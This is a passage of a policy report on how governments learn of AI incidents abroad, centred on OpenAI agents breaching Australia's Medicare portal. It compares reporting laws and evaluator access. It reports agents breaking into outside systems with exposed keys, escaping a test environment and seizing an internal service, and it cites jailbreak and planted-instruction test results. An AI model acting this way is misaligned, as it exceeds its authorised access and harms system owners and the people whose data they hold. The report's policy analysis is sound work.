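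Australia's early information about the breach also came largely from OpenAI, and part of it was wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. On 28 September, OpenAI published a fuller account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then it was listing credentials among what the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It still had no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

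On 24 September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that visits by OpenAI's agents to three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal". But four days later OpenAI reported that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Neither incident seems to have done much damage. Still, a government that learns of an incident from the developer may have to revise its assessment when the developer's account changes, and it should keep its own logs long enough to check that account.

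OpenAI knew by 12 August. If it had told another government that day, that government could have warned Australia 29 days before the email. There is no public evidence that OpenAI told any other government.

From 15 September, Australia had information about the breach that it could share with other governments. Other countries also run health statistics portals, and OpenAI's models might have targeted those too, since OpenAI was setting them research questions on many subjects. But Services Australia's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. This was understandable while staff were still searching the logs for further damage. Still, a country in Australia's position can withhold information from other governments for the same reasons that it resents when a developer withholds information from it. It is unclear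 whether Australia told any allies privately before 24 September.

OpenAI changed its practice quickly after the announcement. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Sydney hearing that it would now notify those affected immediately, even before it fully understood what had happened. By then it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI made these changes without a new law, although political pressure helped, and Kwon said the company would support mandatory disclosure.

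### Slow to notice or slow to tell

In the Medicare case, the two delays can be separated fairly well. The announcement came 97 days after the breach. The first 54 days passed before OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. It then knew for 29 days before telling Australia, and Australian officials had the email for 14 days before the public knew. OpenAI may have noticed a little before 12 August, which would make the first period a few days shorter and the second a few days longer.

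Late detection also accounts for most of the delay in Anthropic's cases. At Hugging Face both delays were short, counting from the break-in, but OpenAI had been slow to act on signs from May onwards. Its staff had seen the activity but had not understood how serious it was, which is a third problem. DseWiki could belong to either group. Reuters wrote in September that OpenAI had disclosed some incidents late because it found them late, and had chosen not to disclose others at all.

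Better sharing between governments would have done little to shorten the time that breaches went unnoticed. If OpenAI had told the US government about the Medicare breach on 12 August, and US officials had phoned the Australian government within the hour, Australia would have heard 29 days earlier. That is a valuable gain when a government website is vulnerable, but Australia would still have heard 54 days after the breach.

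But the two delays are connected, because news of one incident makes people look for others. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July helped OpenAI recognise what its agents had done. OpenAI then searched its old runs and found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic searched its own and found three more incidents. Without that announcement, both companies might have taken much longer to look.

OpenAI could have started its search earlier. If the search began when the company went public on 21 July, it took at most 22 days to find the Medicare breach. A search of the same speed after the 27 June alert might have found the breach by about 19 July. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI knew less in June about what to look for and may have put fewer people on the search. A government that had heard about the June alert could at least have asked OpenAI to search, and could have asked other developers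 to check their own runs.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. If that is true, OpenAI would discover a similar breach within hours or days, and most of the delay before governments learned of it would be the time OpenAI took to tell them. An outside government cannot easily test the claim, and future incidents may differ from this one.

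## Writing incident reporting rules that work across borders

No law required OpenAI to tell Australia that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The EU, California and New York already have laws that require developers to report incidents, but the reports go mainly to the authority that enforces each law. None of these laws guarantees that a foreign country will be told about an incident that caused harm there.

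### What counts as an incident

Most laws define an incident by the harm it causes. The EU AI Act, for example, defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's Senate Bill 53 sets a higher threshold. A loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights, is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased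 catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Whether an incident meets a harm threshold depends partly on luck. Suppose one agent gains administrator access to a hospital's server and leaves without changing anything, while another gets in the same way and deletes the patient records. Both cases reveal the same weakness in the developer's controls, but a definition based on harm may cover only the second.

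American federal agencies define incidents by what the agent does. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which they call "super intelligence" or SI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss falls short of that but makes an incident likely enough that the operator could have foreseen it. Both hospital cases would probably count as incidents under this definition, as would the events of 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken control of an internal service.

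However, the word "uninstructed" leaves out an agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The exclusion makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether its model went wrong by itself, but the hospital has lost its records either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga also criticises the guidance for addressing only the organisations that train or evaluate agents. The executive counts roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says about half reached an outside party. Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but the criticism is fair. A reporting rule would work better if it started from the effect on outsiders and left investigators to establish the cause.

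A reporting rule also has to specify whether it covers unreleased models. The worst incidents of 2026 came from training and testing, so a rule limited to released products would have missed them. Senate Bill 53 covers internal use and requires reports to state whether the incident involved it. Whether EU rules cover unreleased models is disputed. The Code of Practice commits signatories to tracking serious incidents over a model's entire lifecycle, but critics argue that the Act itself does not apply before release.

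None of these laws requires developers to report near misses, though Britain is considering how such reporting could work. It is also exploring changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, partly to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI-related risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

### Who reports, and how fast

Reporting duties usually fall on the developer, which is often the only organisation that can connect an intrusion with a particular model. But Anthropic's agents escaped from a test environment run by another company, Irregular, and the British incident happened in AISI's own tests. An evaluator that notices a problem first has no duty to report it under a law that applies only to developers.

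Contracts could fill part of this gap without new legislation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a NIST workshop on incident management in May, with more than 400 participants, identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendors' responsibilities. A contract can bind a British evaluator and an American developer equally. But incident reports made under it would normally reach only the developer, and a government would still need a law to receive them.

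The legal duties compare as follows.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3 and 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
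| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The Act's serious incidents, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from access to the weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority |
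| New York, RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident reporting measures | Cybersecurity incidents above set thresholds, such as a leak of more than 1 million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; otherwise the provincial cyberspace office |

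China's rule has the shortest reporting deadline, but it covers network incidents, not frontier models specifically. Since November 2025 it has applied to organisations that operate networks in China. The operator of the damaged network, usually the victim, files the report. A separate rule requires providers of generative AI services to report illegal content and illegal use. Neither rule clearly requires a Chinese developer to report an agent that has damaged a system abroad.

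The Medicare breach shows how much the American and European deadlines could matter. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August and emailed Australia on 10 September. If the deadlines had applied to that notice, it would have been due by about 15 August under New York's limit, 17 August under the Code's five-day limit and 27 August under California's 15-day limit. The latest of these dates is two weeks before OpenAI sent the email.

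But none of these deadlines would have shortened the nearly eight weeks in which the breach went unnoticed. The strictest and loosest deadlines differ by only 12 days. Legislators would probably gain more by making developers search their logs than by shortening the deadlines, especially since a deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach gives it some reason not to look.

Short deadlines can also produce bad reports. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if the timetable assumes the company has already found the root cause. The forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code of Practice deals with this problem by splitting the report into a short first notice within days, updates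 at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A first notice can be useful even if it is partly wrong. OpenAI's email was wrong about credentials, but Services Australia learned from it which system to check.

### One incident under each rule

Suppose a company in California is testing a model it has not released. An agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into a server in Frankfurt, whose German owner runs appointment systems for clinics in Australia. The agent copies the contact details of 40,000 patients and takes the system offline for a day. Nobody is hurt, and the developer finds out three weeks later.

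The developer would probably not have to report this to California, because there was no injury and the damage was far below $1 billion. It would have to report only if the agent had also deceived the company in a way that pointed to a catastrophic risk. In that case it would have to tell Cal OES within 15 days, but the law does not require anyone to tell Germany or Australia.

New York's RAISE Act would give much the same result, with a 72-hour deadline, if it covered the model. The Act applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and an unreleased model in California may not meet any of these conditions.

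The EU has the best chance of receiving a report. Copying the patients' details could make the break-in a serious incident, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right and covers a German company even when its customers' patients live in Australia. A developer that had signed the Code would have five days to report the break-in if it treated it as a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 if it treated it only as a breach of rights. It could also argue that the Act does not yet apply to a model in testing. If it did report, the AI Office would learn of the break-in, and the German authorities might too. The Act has no provision for passing the report to Australia.

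China would receive no report because no network there was involved. Even if the server had been in Shanghai, a leak affecting 40,000 people would fall far below the threshold of 1 million.

Ordinary data breach laws would help a little. The German company would have to tell the clinics once it noticed the break-in, and the clinics might then have to tell Australia's privacy regulator. But the clinics would be reporting an unknown intruder. The developer would know that the intruder was its agent, but might not know that the server held Australian data. Canberra could therefore receive a report of a data breach, and Brussels a report of an AI incident, without anyone realising that both described the same event.

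A rule could close most of this gap by requiring the developer to notify every country where it knows, or has good reason to believe, that its agent affected a person or a system. Article 73 of the AI Act already does something similar inside the EU for a different group of products. A company that sells a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred.

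The developer in this example could work out from the server's address that it should tell Germany. It might not discover the Australian connection, so the rule should also require it to tell the server's owner that the developer's agent was responsible. The owner could then include that fact in its notice to the clinics, and Australia would learn of it without help from the American or German government.

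### GovAI's recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief published on 18 September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Zaheed Kara uses the Hugging Face breach to test the existing rules. California officials said the breach fell below their threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

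The brief makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents, so that people can tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
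6. Try out safe harbours, meaning legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure that the industry shares the lessons.

None of the seven calls for a developer to notify the country where the harm occurred. Attribution would help that country most, because the German server's owner could see from its own records that the intruder was a particular company's agent, without waiting for the company to come forward. Preserved data would help later, because a foreign government could still ask the developer, months after the event, to check a specific address and date.

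The recommendation to share lessons would mostly benefit other developers, but it could also help victims. If OpenAI had been required to tell other companies about its agents' behaviour in early July, Anthropic might have found its own incidents and told the victims sooner.

### Australia's review and planned regulator

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published the 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach and accepted them all. Two directly concern reporting. The third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The fourth is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for developers and others who disclose them.

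The eighth recommendation, on criminal law, suggests penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a possible offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Several others concern the government's own readiness. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) lists AI training for agency staff, stronger basic cyber defences and fewer government systems exposed to the internet. The review also asks Australia's AI Safety Institute to consider what research and evaluation capacity it needs, and urges the government to encourage frontier AI companies to do research, training and safety work in the country. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans must report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards they plan for.

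Accepting these recommendations did not create a duty to report. They often recommend only that officials "consider" or "explore" steps, and they set no starting date.

Ministers have promised more than the review recommended. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, they plan a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cyber incidents. It is still unclear how soon companies would have to report an incident. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government expects to announce more details of its national AI standards by the end of 2026 and introduce them in parliament in 2027.

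A duty to notify the Australian government would address the cross-border gap directly, but only for Australia. It would also have to cover internal models that developers do not sell. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was one of these, so a law limited to products on the Australian market would not cover a repeat of the incident that inspired it. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

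An Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This could also help with detection. An expert with access to OpenAI's alerts in June might have asked for a search of old runs weeks before the company began one. Australia cannot simply post officials to San Francisco, but the committee also wants security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train in Australia. A similar condition could secure places for the experts, if companies want Australian data centres enough to accept it.

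Small countries have much less to offer, and few could enforce a notification law against an American company. California could help them with little effort. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and others expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders, and they note that California's Senate Bill 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. If California required each incident report to list the countries affected and confirm that the developer had told them, a country such as Fiji would benefit from a law it could not enforce itself. California could do this without dealing with any foreign government, but it would first have to lower its reporting threshold, or the requirement would apply to very few reports.

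### What a shared form can fix

If every country wrote its own rule, a developer could face dozens of different forms after one incident. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria, in eight groups, cover details such as the date and description of the incident, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the economic sector, and the model and its task. Only seven criteria are mandatory, so a government can accept a brief report and ask for more later.

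The framework uses definitions the OECD had agreed earlier. An "AI incident" involves actual harm, including to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, similar to what others call a near miss. These categories are closer to the EU's than to California's because they do not require deaths or enormous losses.

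A common form would let an official in Canberra compare an Australian report with a German one and recognize that both described the same incident. It would also save developers from rewriting the same facts for each regulator. Participants in the NIST workshop similarly recommended common formats for documenting and reporting incidents, and consistent terms for classifying them.

But the OECD framework is voluntary, and a form does not establish who must send it or where. If California's threshold excludes an incident, there will be nothing to compare. A form also cannot make two investigations equally thorough. One company might write "no other systems affected" after searching every log, and another after searching for an afternoon. A useful form would therefore include a field for what the company searched and how.

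### Objections to wider reporting

Duplicate reporting is a burden, particularly in the first hours, when the people filling in the forms may also have to stop the agent. A common first notice would remove much of that burden. The developer could send each affected country the same page, naming the system, the dates and a contact person, and answer further questions later. Governments can also accept one another's reports. Senate Bill 53 allows Cal OES to recognise a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's, and a country could likewise accept a report made under another country's rules, as long as it received its own copy.

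Companies also worry that broad definitions will send regulators too many trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these would obscure the serious ones, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. The number of known incidents seems manageable so far. The Mitiga executive counts more than 80, which would be about one every day and a half even if all of them had happened between July and October. Near misses would be far more common, so they should have a separate channel. Rules could require a notice within days when an agent enters an outsider's system, and a periodic summary of near misses, like the summaries on internal use that California already receives every three months.

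Some evidence weighs against leaving the reporting of near misses entirely to voluntary channels. The forum's members, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May 2026, but its public announcement in July was what led Anthropic to search its old runs. Either OpenAI did not pass those signs on through the forum or they did not prompt a search. In May, the forum was also still exploring how to extend its sharing to governments.

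The forum's claim that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond is better supported. Services Australia took five days to pass on a single email about the Medicare breach. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find the people to test models and investigate incidents. More than 20 leaders and experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked sharing information and incidents second in importance among ways to improve AI security, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Plans for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness. A government with little money might do well to staff a contact point before it passes a broad reporting law.

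Liability is harder to deal with, because if a candid report can become evidence against a company, its lawyers will remove the most useful sentences. Australia's review points to the country's existing "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use information a company volunteers about a cyberattack, including for enforcement against that company. Companies that report AI incidents on time can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the government is also considering criminal offences for the same kind of event, which could make companies more cautious about what they write.

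A sensible safe harbour would protect the contents of a report filed promptly without excusing the conduct that led to the incident. For instance, a regulator could still act on evidence it found in the breached company's logs. If the safe harbour excused that conduct too, a company could neglect its security for a year and escape any penalty by reporting each breach within 48 hours.

A government's promise not to use an incident report against the company that filed it loses much of its value when the report can reach other countries. If Australia makes that promise to OpenAI, it does not bind the European Commission or someone suing the company in California. A careful lawyer would therefore write the report for the least forgiving reader who might obtain it. Australia could promise to pass reports on only to governments that offer the same protection, but then a country without that protection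 might not receive a warning it needed. One compromise would be to share the basic facts freely, such as which system an agent entered and when, and to protect the company's analysis of its own mistakes.

Separating the facts in this way also helps keep attackers from learning from reports. Until someone repairs the weakness, intruders could follow a notice that explains how an agent got into a health database, and an office that collects such notices from around the world would be an attractive target. The system's owner needs the technical details at once, through a secure, monitored channel. Most governments need only enough to decide whether to check their own systems, and the public can wait for the full account until the repair is done. The rule should set a date for that account, because victims and developers may both want to keep postponing it.

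## Collecting evidence without help from developers or other governments

A government receives an incident report only if a company notices the incident and chooses, or is required, to report it. A government that receives no reports and has no agreement with any developer can still test publicly available models, read what developers and independent evaluators publish, and look for harm on its own territory.

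| Source | What it reveals | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid accounts on closed models | How well public safeguards work; a minimum for capability | From the day of public release | Abilities that the safeguards hide; models not on sale |
| Open-weight models | Capability, refusals and inner workings | About 3 to 5 weeks after release for a full US evaluation | More capable closed models |
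| Developers' documents | The company's own results and arguments | On release day for many system cards; later for risk reports | Redacted evidence and much of the method |
| Evaluators inside companies | An outsider's judgment of internal evidence | Weeks or months after the events | Redacted evidence; companies that admit no evaluators |
| Network logs and victims | Harm at home | Days to months after an intrusion | Intrusions nobody notices; whose agent was responsible |
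| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Facts the company keeps secret | Unpredictably | Whatever the source did not see |

### Testing the models that anyone can use

A government can test a closed model through an ordinary account as soon as the model goes on sale, without telling the developer who the testers are. But the developer can change the model or its filters without notice, so testers should date their results and repeat the most important tests.

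Experienced evaluators find public models difficult to measure too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The best models often solve nearly all the tasks in a capability test, which makes it hard to tell from their scores which model is better.

Open-weight models allow much fuller testing. CAISSI, then called CAISI, began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. The first compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more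 likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's job includes promoting American leadership in AI, so other governments have some reason to treat the results with caution. But they can download the same weights and rerun any test whose questions are public.

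CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how such a test works. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud computers, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check for mistakes in its own setup, it first reproduced a score that DeepSeek had reported. It then used nine benchmarks in five fields, including these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
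|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task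 half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

On this scale DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on the two of the nine that were not public. Still, the eight-month estimate depends on CAISI giving each field equal weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but lost to it badly on PortBench. A government worried about hacking should use the hacking score rather than the average.

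CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds tests of safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software. CAISI downloaded the weights instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not see the questions, but the results may not match what Z.ai's customers experience.

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove them. CAISI's scores may therefore understate what a determined criminal could get from the model. Small choices in testing also affect scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. A government that only downloads a model and types in questions could easily underrate it.

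These evaluations take time. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated 22 days after the model's release, and CAISI published its evaluation of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, after 36 days. AISI and CAISI were faster with Moonshot's Kimi K3, publishing joint results on 23 July 2026, a week after its launch and four days before the company was due to release the weights.

The quick assessment was less thorough. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. They also tested it on The Last Ones, AISI's small, weakly defended network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack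 in one of ten attempts.

A government's own tests can reveal things that foreign institutes have no reason to check. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, the model's answers matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Safeguards might vary by language too. A government whose citizens speak Vietnamese or Swahili cannot assume that American or British testers have tried the model in those languages.

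### What an open-weight model tells you about a closed one

The gap between open-weight and closed models has varied by model, skill and evaluator. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025 and as capable in cyber as one from February 2026. Those gaps are roughly six and four months. In December AISI put the cyber gap at four to six months.

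A model that cannot do something dangerous can be only a few months behind one that can. The most serious outcome in the software-attack benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it in 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it in 20 on average. A government that had tested only Kimi K3 might have concluded that no AI model could yet carry out this kind of attack.

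An official could try to correct for the gap between open and closed models. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model four to six months ahead would complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. But the best models of the spring exceeded that trend, so the correction would have been too small for them.

Governments cannot make the same correction for a model's tendencies or its safeguards. Those come from each developer's training and filters, so testing a Chinese open-weight model reveals almost nothing about whether an unreleased American one would deceive its users. Even two models from one company can differ greatly. OpenAI released GPT-5 and the open-weight gpt-oss in the same week of August 2025. When CAISI compared them on a benchmark of real software flaws, GPT-5 scored 66% and gpt-oss 42%.

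Tests of open-weight models are most useful for assessing what a criminal can do without a company monitoring their use. They also give a minimum estimate of frontier capabilities, since the leading closed models are probably at least as capable.

### What China can learn about American models

China is in a worse position than the United States to collect this evidence. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have published the weights of some of their best models, while the leading American developers keep their best models closed. Chinese testers can study gpt-oss as closely as CAISI studied GLM-5.2, but gpt-oss is much weaker than the American models that China would most want to understand.

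Ordinary accounts are also harder to use, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. A Chinese institute could go through an intermediary abroad, but asking thousands of hacking or biology questions might get the account closed. The institute also could not repeat CAISI's comparison fairly, because CAISI had versions of the American models with the external filters off, which ordinary customers do not have.

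Chinese experts therefore depend heavily on published evidence. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh based their risk analysis on published evaluations, public incident records and expert assessments, and took some of their capability data from Western organisations that track AI progress. Such sources can give a good general picture, but if an American developer and its government both withheld information about a dangerous capability, Chinese officials would have few lawful ways to discover it before release.

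The American advantage depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, CAISI would have to test their models through ordinary accounts too.

### What developers publish

Most developers release a system card with each new model, describing the model and summarising the company's tests. Governments can read the card for free on the day it is released. But it may give few details of how the company reached its results, as NPR reports, so outsiders may be unable to compare the scores with their own.

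Risk reports contain more argument, though much of the evidence stays private. In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the risks from automated AI research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. The report also relied substantially on evidence that METR noted was not public, including internal tests and monitoring. An outside government could have spotted some weaknesses in the survey, but it could not have redone the analysis.

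Anthropic's August report shows how wording can hide uncertainty. The company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may have been true, but it would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed than the company believed.

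Another weakness of safety frameworks is that they often don't say clearly what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous, though telling outsiders this is part of their purpose. Many developers write only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. This leaves officials with few firm promises to quote back to a company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

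Independent evaluators can examine some of what developers leave out. In September 2026 the heads of six American companies signed a White House accord and pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and that METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. Their access excludes customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*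 reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for competitors, but that it may share the designs when a risk question requires it.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at that level. A government should therefore treat a SecureBio review of Anthropic differently from a METR review, even if the two look alike.

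In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the AI research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay may matter as much as a redaction to a foreign government, because the model could already be in use on its territory while it waits for the findings.

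These arrangements are an improvement, but the companies still choose their evaluators and set most of the terms. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four, although an industry standard suggests that independent evaluations often need at least 20. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, also has a business relationship with the company to promote its products. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it has disclosed that free use of models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

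Governments can also draw on METR's expertise, since METR works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. But the METR team embedded at Anthropic has signed binding agreements that prevent it from passing on what it learns there, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

Companies have reasons to limit what they share. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several frontier developers is an obvious target for attackers, including governments.

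### What redaction removed from METR's November assessment

Before the October agreement, METR had begun a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

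METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI doing or assisting with research.

Part of the basis for this is public. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But different ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow start, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

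With only this evidence, a careful reader might believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. METR had seen more evidence and gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks.

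Of the missing details, those about bottlenecks probably matter most to a government. Further acceleration of research at Anthropic depends on whether the company runs short of something, such as computing power for experiments or good data. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said its view had changed several times as it received more information. An official in Paris or Tokyo cannot see that information, so they cannot tell how easily METR's view might change again.

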